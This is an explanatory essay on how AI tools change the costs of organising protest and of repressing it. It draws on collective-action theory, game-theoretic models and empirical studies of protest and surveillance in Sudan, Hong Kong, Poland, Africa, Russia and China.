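# How AI changes the costs of collective action for dissidents and for regimes

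## What makes protest costly to organise and costly to prevent?

Political protest is a form of collective action, in which many people act together, often at personal risk, to win something none of them could win alone. Authoritarian rulers survive partly by stopping such action early. They look for organisers before a crowd forms and try to make everyone else afraid to join. Organising protest and preventing it both take time, money and labour. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do things such as recognise faces, sort messages or write text, reduces some of that labour. Whether dissidents or rulers gain more depends on which costs were holding each of them back. Sociologists, economists and political scientists were studying that question long before AI.

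### Why people who want change stay at home

Most research on the costs of protest goes back to an argument that the economist Mancur Olson made in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Contrary to the usual assumption among scholars, Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. A successful campaign benefits the whole group, including those who did nothing, while the cost of campaigning falls only on those who campaign. Suppose a fairer government would be worth 1,000 dollars to each citizen, and one more marcher raises the chance of getting it by one in a million. Marching is then worth, on average, a tenth of a cent to her, which is less than her bus fare, even before she considers the risk of a night in a cell. If everyone reasons this way, nobody marches and nobody gets the fairer government. This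 is the collective action problem, in which a shared goal fails because each person would rather let others bear the cost and risk of pursuing it. Economists call the people who hang back free riders.

Olson allowed exceptions. Small groups sometimes act voluntarily to some extent, and large ones can act if somebody coerces the members or offers a separate reward that only participants receive. He wrote mostly about unions, cartels and farm lobbies, and the economist Gordon Tullock applied his reasoning to revolt in 1971. The awkward result, as Shadmehr (2019) puts it in *Protest Puzzles*, is that revolutions should not happen.

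Protests happen partly because the risk to each protester falls as the crowd grows. Police can arrest most of a crowd of twenty but very few of a crowd of two hundred thousand. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe therefore treats protest as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part provided that enough others do. Unlike free riders, who prefer to stay at home however many others march, these people would gladly go if they were sure of company, so an organiser only has to convince them that others will come. The marchers need not agree about much, either. Chwe's imaginary protest has militants who will turn out with a handful of others, moderates who wait until marching looks reasonable, and hangers-on who just like a big crowd.

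Changing expectations requires people to know that others have the information too. In Chwe's example, two colleagues are on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to get off for a drink. Each would like to go if the other does. Even if both hear the shout, they may stay on, because neither can tell whether the other heard. Eye contact solves the problem by creating common knowledge, which means that each knows about the invitation, knows that the other knows, and so on. A speech in a square also creates common knowledge, in a way that a thousand private conversations with the same content do not.

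On this account, censors have good reason to target public messages most heavily, including mass meetings, newspapers, flags and even graffiti. Chwe applies the same logic to bread in Egypt. Riots broke out when President Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of a loaf in 1977. Later governments gradually shrank the loaf and quietly added cheaper maize flour. Buyers could notice these changes but couldn't be sure how many others had. Chwe's short article *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015) describes some experimental support, a study by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. An audio soap opera against domestic violence had no significant effect on people's attitudes when they heard it at home on a CD player, but the same programme did when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. Only the publicity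 differed, though one village is thin evidence and listeners there did not risk prison.

### Hidden opinions and tipping points

Expectations are harder to form under a repressive government because people often hide their real political views in public out of fear or caution. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs reputation and integrity. Reputation is the rewards and punishments that follow from taking a side, which are greater when that side has more supporters. Integrity is the discomfort of professing what she does not believe. She ignores her own effect on who ends up in power because it is tiny. While the opposition looks small, reputation outweighs integrity, and she supports the ruler in public even if she dislikes the regime. As the opposition seems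 to grow, the balance shifts, soonest for those who dislike the regime most.

A government that most people privately detest can look unshakeable and then collapse after a minor shock. Kuran's main example is Iran. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who was about to replace him, was telling close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The theory is hard to test because it depends on opinions that people conceal, and after any revolution anyone can claim that the discontent was there all along. Still, it identifies a drawback of repression that rulers easily overlook. Frightened citizens hide their opposition, so the government cannot tell how widespread it is.

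Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how one person can determine whether a protest spreads. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he joins. Granovetter's example is a riot in a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone, because nobody else would join after seeing only one rioter.

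Let *F*(*k*) be the number of people whose threshold is *k* or lower, and let *n* be the number who have joined so far. At the next step, *F*(*n*) people have joined, and growth stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. In the original square, *F*(*k*) = *k* + 1 until everybody has joined, so the crowd grows by one person at each step. In the altered square, *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) = 1, so the crowd stops growing at one person.

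The average thresholds in the two squares are 49.5 and 49.51, too close for an opinion poll to distinguish. Granovetter warns against inferring people's views from the outcome, since a reporter would describe the crowd that rioted as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lunatic. The example also suggests why a ruler might spend money on identifying particular people, since police could stop the riot with a single arrest if they found the one person with a threshold of 1.

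All of this assumes that people are more likely to protest when they expect a larger crowd, but a careful test found the opposite. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked more than 1,200 students at a Hong Kong university how many of their fellow students they expected at the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. The day before the march, the researchers told a random subset the true share of students in the study who planned to go, 17 per cent. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and became more likely to march. This looks like Olson's free riding, though the researchers also found that students associated a bigger march with a higher risk of a crackdown. The researchers do not think the result applies to every protest. Hong Kong's march belonged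 to a long-running movement, in a city whose government at that time still protected basic rights of association and expression. They expect coordination to matter more in a one-off confrontation that will end with the dictator gone or the movement crushed.

Fear of punishment does not always decide whether people protest. Thousands of people gathered in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, and according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a study of East Germany's collapse, no group had organised them. Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed the city's residents a year later for *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*. Political discontent, weighted by how much influence people thought they had, explained much of who had joined the 1989 demonstrations. Expected repression did not help explain it. However, respondents were recalling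 their fears after the regime had gone, and may well have remembered them as weaker than they were.

### What organisers pay

An organiser in a repressive state has five kinds of cost to meet.

- Finding allies. Where people falsify their preferences, sympathisers look like everyone else, and sounding out the wrong person can end in arrest.
- Building trust. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Protests*, a review of the research, find that sharing political views with friends and family is a strong predictor of who protests, under democracies and autocracies alike. Ties like that take years to form.
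- Agreeing on a time, a place and a form of action. People who are willing to march still have to turn up at the same corner on the same day.
- Producing material. Somebody must write the leaflets, design the posters, edit the videos and translate the demands.
- Bearing the risk of punishment, which weighs most on those who go first, before there is a crowd to hide in.

Making a protest easier to organise can also make it easier to prevent, because the easiest way to coordinate strangers is to announce the plan, and the police can read announcements too. *Coordinated Dis-Coordination* (Hassan 2023) examines this problem in Sudan's 2018–19 uprising against Omar al-Bashir, drawing on more than a hundred interviews and focus groups. An opposition coalition, the Forces for Freedom and Change, circulated protest schedules online. Turnout was modest and repression heavy, since security forces knew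 where to wait. Some neighbourhood groups then used the schedule as cover, keeping the announced day and hour but secretly gathering somewhere else. Others held back, watched for violence at the main site, and started a second protest elsewhere to draw officers away, a tactic they called *takhfīf*, or lightening. The main march lost people to these side events, but the organisers accepted this because they judged that the confusion hurt the security forces more. According to Hassan, such tactics work best against security forces that are small, underfunded and poor at surveillance.

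### What rulers pay

The regime's bill is longer than it looks from the street.

- Detection: finding out that organising is under way and who is behind it. Traditionally this means informants, and people to read and listen.
- Identification: putting a name to a face, phone or account that is already under suspicion.
- Censorship. Someone has to find the messages and remove them quickly, and a vanished post can itself alert readers that something has happened. Switching off the internet is quicker but stops shops and banks as well.
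- Punishment, with the police, courts and prisons that it requires.
- Paying and trusting agents. Officers can be lazy, corrupt or sympathetic to the crowd. Hassan notes that once a movement snowballs, those with orders to put it down may change sides, which political scientists call defection.
- Backlash, the added protest that repression or surveillance itself provokes. In Hong Kong in 2014, thousands marched spontaneously after pictures of police violence spread on television and social media.

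A ruler can rely less on one method of control only by relying more on another. Targeted repression, the punishment of selected people, requires a government to detect and identify its opponents reliably. A government that can't do this can beat or jail whoever is nearby, but then staying at home no longer guarantees safety, and the backlash grows. It can also try co-optation, buying compliance with benefits such as subsidised bread, jobs or policy concessions, but that costs money and has to come in time. As demonstrations spread in 1978, the Shah of Iran abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his own former ministers. Kuran argues that the Shah was losing support too fast for any concession to look sincere.

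### Before, during and after

Organisers and the state face different costs before and during a protest. Beforehand, organisers look for allies and agree on a plan while the state tries to find them. The state can infiltrate groups at this stage or use pre-emptive repression, meaning action against people before they protest. The movement is also at its smallest, and each arrest does the most damage. During the protest, the size of the crowd helps protect marchers, who need to know from minute to minute where the police are, while police commanders need to know where the crowd is heading.

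Marchers lose the protection of the crowd once they go home, if the police can work out who was there. Organisers also have to keep people coming back. Cantoni and Kao's review found that, in a database covering 1980 to 2020, the number of cities with protests drops by an average of 40 per cent within a week of a movement's peak, and by more in autocracies and weak democracies. The figure is rough because the database relies on automated coding of news reports. Still, taking part has some lasting effect. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used randomly assigned incentives to get Hong Kong students to one protest and found them more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

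### Where AI comes in

Digital repression is the use of surveillance, censorship, online propaganda and network shutdowns against opponents. It is older than today's AI, and much of it still doesn't use AI. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, describe AI as one layer on top of biometric databases, internet filters, device tracking and payment systems. They argue that it adds speed, scale and the ability to adjust through feedback. For example, police might arrest a protester a week after a march using camera footage of the crowd, identity photographs held by a ministry and location records from a phone company. Machine learning may only have matched the face to the photograph, or it may not have been used at all, but news coverage will often call both cases AI surveillance.

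The AI in that example is recognition software, which reduces a face or voice to a set of numbers and looks for the closest match among stored ones. It makes people easier to identify, but it is of little use without a large collection of labelled faces or voices, which usually only a state has.

Classification and prediction systems sort or score things, for example by flagging a post as forbidden or rating a person as likely to cause trouble. Regimes use them mainly for detection and censorship. Carrozza and colleagues point to Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities use biometric data and phone tracking to calculate risk scores for the Uyghur population. Granovetter's two squares are a reason for caution about predicting protests, because a system might learn a great deal about who is discontented and still miss the one difference that decides whether a crowd forms.

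Generative models produce new text, images, sound or video. The most important for this subject are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and can read, summarise, classify and write. An agent is an LLM with access to tools, so it can search the web, send messages and carry out tasks with many steps. Because LLMs can classify as well as generate, the same model can draft a leaflet and search a million intercepted messages for the people planning to hand it out. Generative models are also more widely available than recognition systems. An organiser cannot get access to the interior ministry's photograph archive, but she may well be able to use a chatbot much like the censor's.

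## If AI cuts costs on both sides, who should gain in theory?

If an organiser and a censor can use much the same chatbot, both save labour. The savings may not cancel out, because the two sides use that labour for different things and each reacts to what it expects the other to do. Political scientists and economists have built simple models of this contest. Most are about surveillance and digital technology in general, but their logic depends only on costs falling, whatever technology lowers them.

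### One person's decision

Take a citizen who is deciding whether to go to a protest. She goes if

*B* + *S* > *E* + *p* × *L*

*B* is the expected benefit, meaning the value she puts on success multiplied by how much her own presence raises the chance of it. *S* is the social reward, such as the respect of her friends or the relief of saying in public what she thinks. *E* is the effort of going, including finding out where and when. *p* is the probability that the state will punish her for going, and *L* is the severity of the punishment.

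Olson's argument makes *B* tiny, a tenth of a cent in the earlier example. Shadmehr gets a larger figure by assuming that people care about each other. In his model, a person on the margin between going and staying puts the chance that she decides the outcome at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other citizens. If a fairer government is worth 1,000 dollars to her, and she values the same gain to each fellow citizen at a hundredth of that, then success in a country with a million fellow citizens is worth about ten million dollars to her. A one-in-a-million chance of deciding it is worth about ten dollars. The figure is the same in a country of fifty million, because the number of people she would help grows as fast as her chance of deciding the outcome shrinks.

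Invented values for the other terms show how they interact. Let *B* be 10 dollars, *S* 30 and *E* 15, and let *L*, a spell in jail and a lost job, be 5,000. She goes only if *p* is below 0.5 per cent. If the police can punish at most 500 people, the crowd must exceed 100,000, which is her threshold. If AI tools save her all of the effort, she will accept a risk of up to 0.8 per cent, and her threshold drops to 62,500. Reducing effort therefore lowers thresholds, but where punishment is heavy, effort is not the main thing keeping her at home.

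Recognition software affects *p*. If the police can name one marcher in ten from camera footage and punish them over the following months, her risk is 10 per cent whether a thousand people march or a million. But courts and prisons would struggle to deal with 100,000 people from a march of a million. The state could use a lighter penalty that needs no courtroom, such as a 200-dollar fine, but a 10 per cent risk of that fine costs her 20 dollars on average, and with these numbers she marches.

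| Term | How AI can help organisers | How AI can help the regime |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, expected benefit | Makes the case for change in every local language | Floods social media with claims that protest is hopeless |
| *S*, social reward | Helps sympathisers find each other | Makes people wary of one another |
| *E*, effort | Takes over planning, translation and design | Removes announcements, so people have to search for them |
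| *p*, probability of punishment | Draws a bigger crowd and tracks police movements | Matches faces, phones and accounts to names |
| *L*, severity of punishment | Little effect | Little effect, since courts, prisons and employers carry it out |

Her decision depends on what she believes *p* to be, which may be far from its true value. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical model of when people hold back, cites a drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics in June 2013, immediately after news broke of PRISM, an online surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. Punishments had not changed; readers had only learned that somebody might be watching. Looking something up is very different from marching, but the example suggests that a regime can gain from advertising its AI even if the system works badly.

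### How many arrests stop a crowd?

Thresholds also determine how many people the police have to arrest to prevent a riot. Granovetter describes a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. If we extend his example so that the police arrest the person with threshold 0 before he acts, nobody else starts, so one arrest is enough.

If AI makes organising easier and lowers every threshold by five, with zero as the minimum, the six people whose thresholds were 0 to 5 are all willing to go out alone. The next person needs one companion, the one after that needs two, and so on. If the police arrest five of the six, the sixth still brings out the next person and the crowd grows to 95. The police have to arrest all six to prevent the protest. In general, lowering every threshold by *d* raises the number of arrests needed from 1 to *d* + 1.

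If the regime could prevent a riot before AI by arresting one person, at a cost of 600 dollars, and dissidents' use of AI means it must now arrest six, prevention would cost 3,600 dollars. But the regime has AI too. Once AI cuts the cost of an arrest to 100 dollars, prevention costs 600 dollars again, and if the cost of an arrest falls below 100 dollars, the regime is better off than it was before either side had AI.

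It also has to find the right people more reliably. Suppose the police have a 90 per cent chance of finding any given person who is ready to start. In the original crowd, they fail one time in ten. In the new crowd they have to find all six, and if each search succeeds or fails independently, they succeed only 53 per cent of the time. To get back to 90 per cent, they would need a better than 98 per cent chance of finding each person. Officers could make up for a miss by quickly arresting somebody with a slightly higher threshold, but they would have to do it while the crowd was forming.

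Surveillance can prevent a riot without any arrests by making people afraid. If it raises every threshold in the original crowd by one, the instigator waits for somebody else to begin, and nobody does. But repression can also cause backlash by lowering thresholds. Suppose the instigator's arrest angers the onlookers enough to lower each of their thresholds by one. The person who needed one companion now needs none, and all 99 remaining people riot. Another arrest that caused the same anger would fail in the same way.

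### Telling the public without telling the police

A public call to protest lowers thresholds, but it also raises *p* at the place it names, as Hassan found in Sudan. The first march that the organisers publicised, on 25 December 2018, drew about 5,000 people. It was the largest rally until then against Omar al-Bashir's government, and security forces violently broke it up. One activist said that officers at an announced site arrested people for checking their phones too often before the protest began. By April 2019 the security forces had killed between 100 and 200 protesters and detained around 2,000.

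The opposition coalition kept publishing its schedules. One leader told Hassan that the idea was to challenge the regime in the open, and many in the movement blamed the failure of an uprising in 2013 on poor organisation. Neighbourhood committees ran secret and decoy protests alongside the main ones. In effect, everybody knew the date but only trusted people knew the place. The committees did background checks on neighbours who wanted to join and shared locations by word of mouth or in small private WhatsApp groups. During a main protest, some committees kept a member at home to watch the internet and tell other neighbourhoods when they needed to draw police away. One organiser reckoned that if all the surrounding districts blocked their streets at once, ten or fifteen of the twenty police trucks in his district would have to leave.

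The regime responded. It deployed more officers, stationed some at major crossroads, sent others in advance to neighbourhoods that had been active, and began trying to infiltrate the committees. On 6 April hundreds of thousands of people came out, and five days later the security forces removed al-Bashir. Hassan does not claim that the decoys caused this. Software that sifted intercepted messages or spotted a crowd gathering on camera would make the private part of such a plan harder to keep secret.

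Some public signals give the police little to act on. *Public Communication can Facilitate Low-Risk Coordination under Surveillance* (2021), which models how rebels learn how many they are, mentions a "slow-motion" day that opponents of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship organised in Chile. Anyone in the street could see how many others were moving slowly, but an officer would have had trouble proving that any one of them was doing it for political reasons.

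Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* argues that surveillance itself can help people coordinate. In its model, the government has to decide whether to repress without knowing enough about its citizens. Surveillance gives it intelligence on dissidents and shows it how good or bad the status quo is. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear.

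The result can reverse when citizens have public information, such as news of a shortage. People who know the government is watching also know it will notice dissent, so they can use dissent to draw its attention to political and economic problems. In the joining condition, surveillance raises *B* as well as *p*. Because everyone has the same news, people can end up acting together even if none of them values that for its own sake. This distorts what the government learns from watching them, because a thousand people reacting to one news story reveal less than a thousand people each reacting to their own experience. In the model, expected repression then falls.

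The argument requires public information and a government that still has something to learn from dissent and might respond with something other than arrests. Nandong concludes that the effectiveness of advanced surveillance depends on how much repression people expect. If citizens are sure that the authorities will jail anyone who complains, they will not want to attract attention.

### When each side anticipates the other

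*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses a game between a government and an opposition group to model what happens when both sides' costs fall together and both know it. The government chooses its effort *r* in pre-emptive repression, and the group chooses its effort *d* in organising dissent. Neither sees the other's choice. In the paper's worked example, *r* is also the probability that the government crushes the group early, and *d* is the probability that the group brings down the government if the group survives. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − *r*) × *d*.

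Effort costs the government *r*²/2*t* and the group *d*²/2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology, so better technology lowers the cost of effort for both. Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and removing it is worth 1 to the group. The government does best by setting *r* = *t* × *d*, so it represses more when it expects more organising. The group does best by setting *d* = *t* × (1 − *r*), so it organises less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations together gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *d* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), and the probability that the government falls is *t*/(1 + *t*²)².

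| Technology, *t* | Government crushes the group early, *r* | A surviving group succeeds, *d* | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

When technology is poor, improvements help the opposition more than the government. The government is in most danger when the level of technology, *t*, is about 0.58, and every improvement after that makes it safer. Once *t* passes 1, the opposition also reduces its own efforts, even though better technology makes organising easier, because it expects the government to crush it.

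This happens because more organising prompts more repression, while more repression discourages organising. Dragu and Lupu also work out what happens if technology helps only the opposition and leaves the cost of repression unchanged. The government's chance of falling is then *t*/(1 + *t*)², which drops from 25 per cent at *t* = 1 to 16 per cent at *t* = 4 because the government responds to the threat by spending more on prevention. That extra spending still leaves it worse off, and it would rather ban the new tool. If technology helps only the government, its chance of falling drops from 25 per cent to 4 per cent over the same range.

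A government that can block the organisers' tools and keep its own has a large advantage. Dragu and Lupu give examples of technologies that mainly help one side. WhatsApp may make organising easier without giving the state much that is new, and facial recognition is of little use to an opposition group. Dragu and Lupu add that activists often see the uses of a new technology before the bureaucracy does, and may be the only ones to benefit from it until the bureaucracy catches up.

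Whichever side the technology helps, pre-emptive repression rises, and so does the probability that the government stops the group early. These results hold well beyond the worked example, but the turning point at 0.58 comes from its particular formulas. Nobody can measure *t* for a real country, so the model cannot show which side of the peak China or Iran is on. It does imply that researchers who study only movements that reached the streets will underestimate how much technology helps rulers, because they miss the groups that the state stopped beforehand. Likewise, a fall in the number of protesters shot may mean only that fewer protests started. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (2021) adds that a ruler who can pick out committed opponents has less need to buy off the whole population with public services.

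The model leaves out two things that could change the answer. It treats the opposition as a single player, so no members can free-ride or wait for others to go first. It also assumes that repression only discourages people and never provokes a backlash. Evidence from Hong Kong bears on the first omission, and evidence from Poland on the second.

### Do people join because others do?

Cascades require people to become more willing to protest as they expect more people to join, but the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues found the reverse. The researchers rewarded students for accurate guesses about turnout, told some of them the true share who planned to march, and then asked for a second guess to see whose expectations had moved. They analysed students who had guessed too low separately from those who had guessed too high, because the true figure raised expectations in the first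 group and lowered them in the second, and an average over all the students could have hidden both effects.

The researchers relied on students to report their own attendance, but a separate test suggested that the students answered sensitive political questions honestly. The students also do not seem to have been trying to please the experimenters. If they had been, hearing that a march was popular should have made them more likely to go, but it did not.

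The researchers offer three explanations, each corresponding to a term in the joining condition. If a march needs a certain number of people to succeed, each extra person matters less once that number seems likely to be reached, which lowers *B*. The students feared a crackdown on a big march, so *p* need not fall as the crowd grows. Turning up to a small march is a stronger sign of commitment, which raises *S*. Consistent with this, students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had more politically extreme friends than other marchers did. The researchers call the evidence for all three explanations suggestive.

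Shadmehr shows how the same calculation can produce both free-riding and cascades. A person is most likely to make the difference when the share of people she expects to protest equals the share needed for success. Suppose she expects 17 per cent to go, then hears it will be 25. If success takes only 5 per cent, there were already enough people, and she now has even less reason to go. If it takes 40 per cent, the goal is now closer, and she has more reason to go. Modest aims, such as keeping a movement alive with an annual march, therefore encourage free-riding, while an attempt to topple a strong regime encourages people to join when others do.

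On this account, an AI campaign that led everyone to expect a huge turnout would help a revolution and might hurt a routine march. Shadmehr also finds that, under some conditions, a regime becomes more likely to fall as the share of people needed to overthrow it grows, because more people feel needed. Technology that makes a ruler harder to remove could therefore leave him slightly less secure than he looks.

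### When surveillance provokes protest

Poland's communist government ran a large network of secret police officers and informers, and its files let researchers test whether surveillance kept people quiet. They counted the secret police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, for every year from 1945 to 1989. They compared these numbers with 276 protests, mostly strikes, held between 1980 and 1986 by Solidarity, the independent trade union that became a mass movement against the regime. When they compared each municipality with itself over time and adjusted for events that affected the whole region, one additional officer was associated with a rise of 0.16 standard deviations in protests (a standard deviation measures how widely the number of protests varied). Without those adjustments, the figure was 0.09.

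Governments send more police to places where they expect trouble, so a link between surveillance and protest doesn't by itself show that surveillance causes protest. To get around this, the researchers looked at Catholic priests whom the secret police had turned into informers in the regime's early years, often by blackmail, and who then helped recruit others. The Church opposed the regime and decided where priests served, mostly to fill vacancies, so whether a town had a priest whom the police could turn was arguably a matter of luck. When the researchers counted only the surveillance that resulted from these priests, they again found that more surveillance led to more protest.

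The method works only if the priests affected later protests through surveillance alone. This is plausible because the police kept the priests' role secret, but the priests could have had other effects in the decades between the 1950s and the strikes of the 1980s. The evidence also comes from few places, since only 49 of the municipalities ever had an officer.

Interviews and 62 written testimonies by dissidents suggest two reasons for the result. One is anger, the emotion that dissidents most often linked with surveillance in their testimonies. The other is that informers made everybody a suspect, which gave people a reason to prove their loyalty in public. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, the opposition group that met there suspected him of working for the police. Its members asked him to take part in a public hunger strike and let him in after he agreed.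 In the joining condition, surveillance had raised *S*, because open defiance now earned trust that was otherwise hard to get. However, these testimonies come from people whom the police failed to silence, and people who were frightened into giving up had less reason to write memoirs.

Surveillance was also associated with less shirking, a quieter form of resistance. The state expected people to do unpaid work on some Saturdays, but many signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less shirking. The researchers attribute the drop to opposition leaders, who kept their members in line to avoid giving the authorities an excuse for violence.

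According to the researchers, surveillance produced this backlash because it was visible, constant and reached into most of life. They expect digital surveillance to provoke less because it is harder to notice, people can partly avoid it by staying offline, and it does not turn neighbours into informers. They describe this as speculation, and AI weakens the second reason, since staying offline does not protect people from street cameras that recognise faces.

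Angry citizens also need an organisation that can use their anger. Poles were angry in the 1970s too, but before Solidarity existed they held only a few spontaneous protests. Dragu and Lupu name Solidarity as the kind of group that becomes less likely to emerge as technology improves.

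## Did earlier digital tools help protesters or rulers more?

The record of mobile phones and social media is the nearest thing to a test of Dragu and Lupu's model. These tools made organising easier and also gave the state new ways to watch organisers. Researchers have studied them for over a decade, some with careful designs. Their results don't measure the effects of AI, though, because a phone network or social media site carries messages between people but doesn't write them, judge what they mean or recognise faces in a crowd.

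### The hope of a "liberation technology"

The political scientist Larry Diamond popularised the phrase "liberation technology" in a 2010 article. He and other optimists, such as the writer Clay Shirky, argued that phones and the internet were cheap, open and hard to control centrally, so people barred from normal politics by their governments could use them to inform each other and act together. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell replied that online contacts are too weak to hold a risky movement together and may even draw people away from offline action. The writer Evgeny Morozov warned that governments would use the same tools for surveillance and propaganda.

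The Arab Spring uprisings of 2010 to 2012 seemed to support the optimists. Activists in Tunisia and Egypt used social media to coordinate in ways that their governments at first found hard to counter, as the political scientist Erica Chenoweth recalls in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*. But protesters there also had many other reasons to come out, and a few famous cases can't show what would have happened without Facebook. To find out, researchers needed to compare places that were alike except in their access to the technology.

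### Phones in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, used lightning to separate the effect of mobile coverage on protest from the effects of other local differences. Phones tend to arrive first in cities and richer areas, which differ from other places in many ways that affect protest. But lightning damages phone equipment, and mobile coverage across Africa grew more slowly in areas with frequent lightning. They compared small areas within the same country between 1998 and 2012, using the differences in coverage that lightning could explain. Lightning had no connection with protest before mobile phones were available, which suggests that it affected protest only through coverage.

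Mobile phone coverage increased protest only during economic downturns. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, Manacorda and Tesei report that when economic growth falls by about four percentage points, protests per person rise by 8 to 23 per cent more in an area with full coverage than in an area with none, depending on the protest database used. The effect was larger in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

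Mobile phone coverage may also have helped journalists hear about protests, which would exaggerate its measured effect on protest, but surveys that asked people whether they had protested gave very similar results. The surveys also suggest that information and coordination each account for about half of the effect. The networks were mostly second-generation, good for calls and text messages, and Manacorda and Tesei warn that mobile internet may have worked differently.

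### VK in Russia

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the role of VK, Russia's most popular social network, in the protests of December 2011, which followed fraud in parliamentary elections. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited other students there. They brought in friends and relatives from home, so VK caught on sooner in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's time. The paper compares cities by how many students they sent in his five-year cohort. It adjusts for how many they sent a few years earlier and later, because a city that always sends many students to St Petersburg may be unusual in other ways.

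"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" estimates that, across 625 cities, a 10 per cent increase in users of the social network VK raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the December 2011 parliamentary election by 4.6 percentage points, and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

In an *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported that the coordinates for 58 cities were wrong, so their analysis had adjusted for the wrong distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the correct distances, the number of Durov's fellow students from a city no longer reliably predicted how many people there used VK, and the method failed. They attribute this to the two distances being so closely correlated that the calculation can't separate their effects. Adjusting for either distance alone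 gives results close to the original. Their preferred solution, using driving distances, gives estimates of 4.3 percentage points and about 18 per cent.

This explanation is plausible, and in the corrected results, cities that sent more students in Durov's cohort still had more protests. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4.3-point estimate runs from about 1.6 to nearly 12.

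The researchers think that VK mainly made it easier for people who were already angry to act together. It does not seem to have turned people against the government, since cities with more users gave pro-government candidates at least as many votes as other cities did. Its effect was greater in larger cities, which also had fewer protests when their users were split between VK and Facebook. People discussed the election fraud on both sites, but they could see which friends were going to a march only if they used the same one.

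### Weibo in China

Russian organisers could use VK to arrange their protests. China's censors remove such posts, so China is a harder test of whether social media helps protesters. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. They measured how closely cities were connected by how often users in one city reposted messages from another, leaving out posts about protests and strikes. Then they checked whether a protest in one city made protests more likely in closely connected cities. Such cities might have protested at similar times anyway, so they subtracted the extent to which protests had spread between the same cities before Weibo existed.

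They estimate that, through Weibo, a protest in one city raised the probability of protests elsewhere within two days by 34 per cent relative to the average. The figure for strikes was 21 per cent, but they are less sure of it because it changes when they account for mobile phone use. Protests mostly inspired others about the same issue, but some inspired protests about different issues. In January 2013 a worker in Guangzhou who was demanding unpaid wages set off a bomb vest, killing one person and injuring seven, including himself. Users in nine closely connected cities were the first to repost the news. Within two days, three of those cities had protests, over factory rules, a polluting plant and seized land. The researchers found no sign that anybody had coordinated these protests, though the timing could be chance in a single case.

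The researchers simulated the period 1,000 times with Weibo and without it to estimate how much it enlarged waves of protest. With Weibo, the largest wave in a single week of 2013 reached, on average, 28 cities with about 15 per cent of China's population. Without it, the largest wave reached 11 cities with 6 per cent. The data come from the US-based broadcaster Radio Free Asia, whose reporters may have found protests more easily once people were posting about them, though the researchers argue that this does not explain their results.

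More protests did not necessarily put the government in more danger. Most were about local grievances such as land, wages and pollution, and the central government tolerates many such protests, partly because it learns from them where local officials are failing. The effect was strongest in the first two days and too small to detect after about a week.

### What the censors left alone

Weibo helped protests spread, but people rarely used it to plan them. Qin and colleagues found 15 calls for action in a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, and none in a sample of 1,000 posts about strikes. Only two of the posts about protests gave a time and place. Staff at China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that supports Chinese workers, told the researchers that strikers usually arranged the details by private message. Posts on Weibo mostly reported what had caused a protest or expressed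 anger and sympathy.

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Even vitriolic criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to disappear than other posts. Censors targeted posts connected with events that might bring people together.

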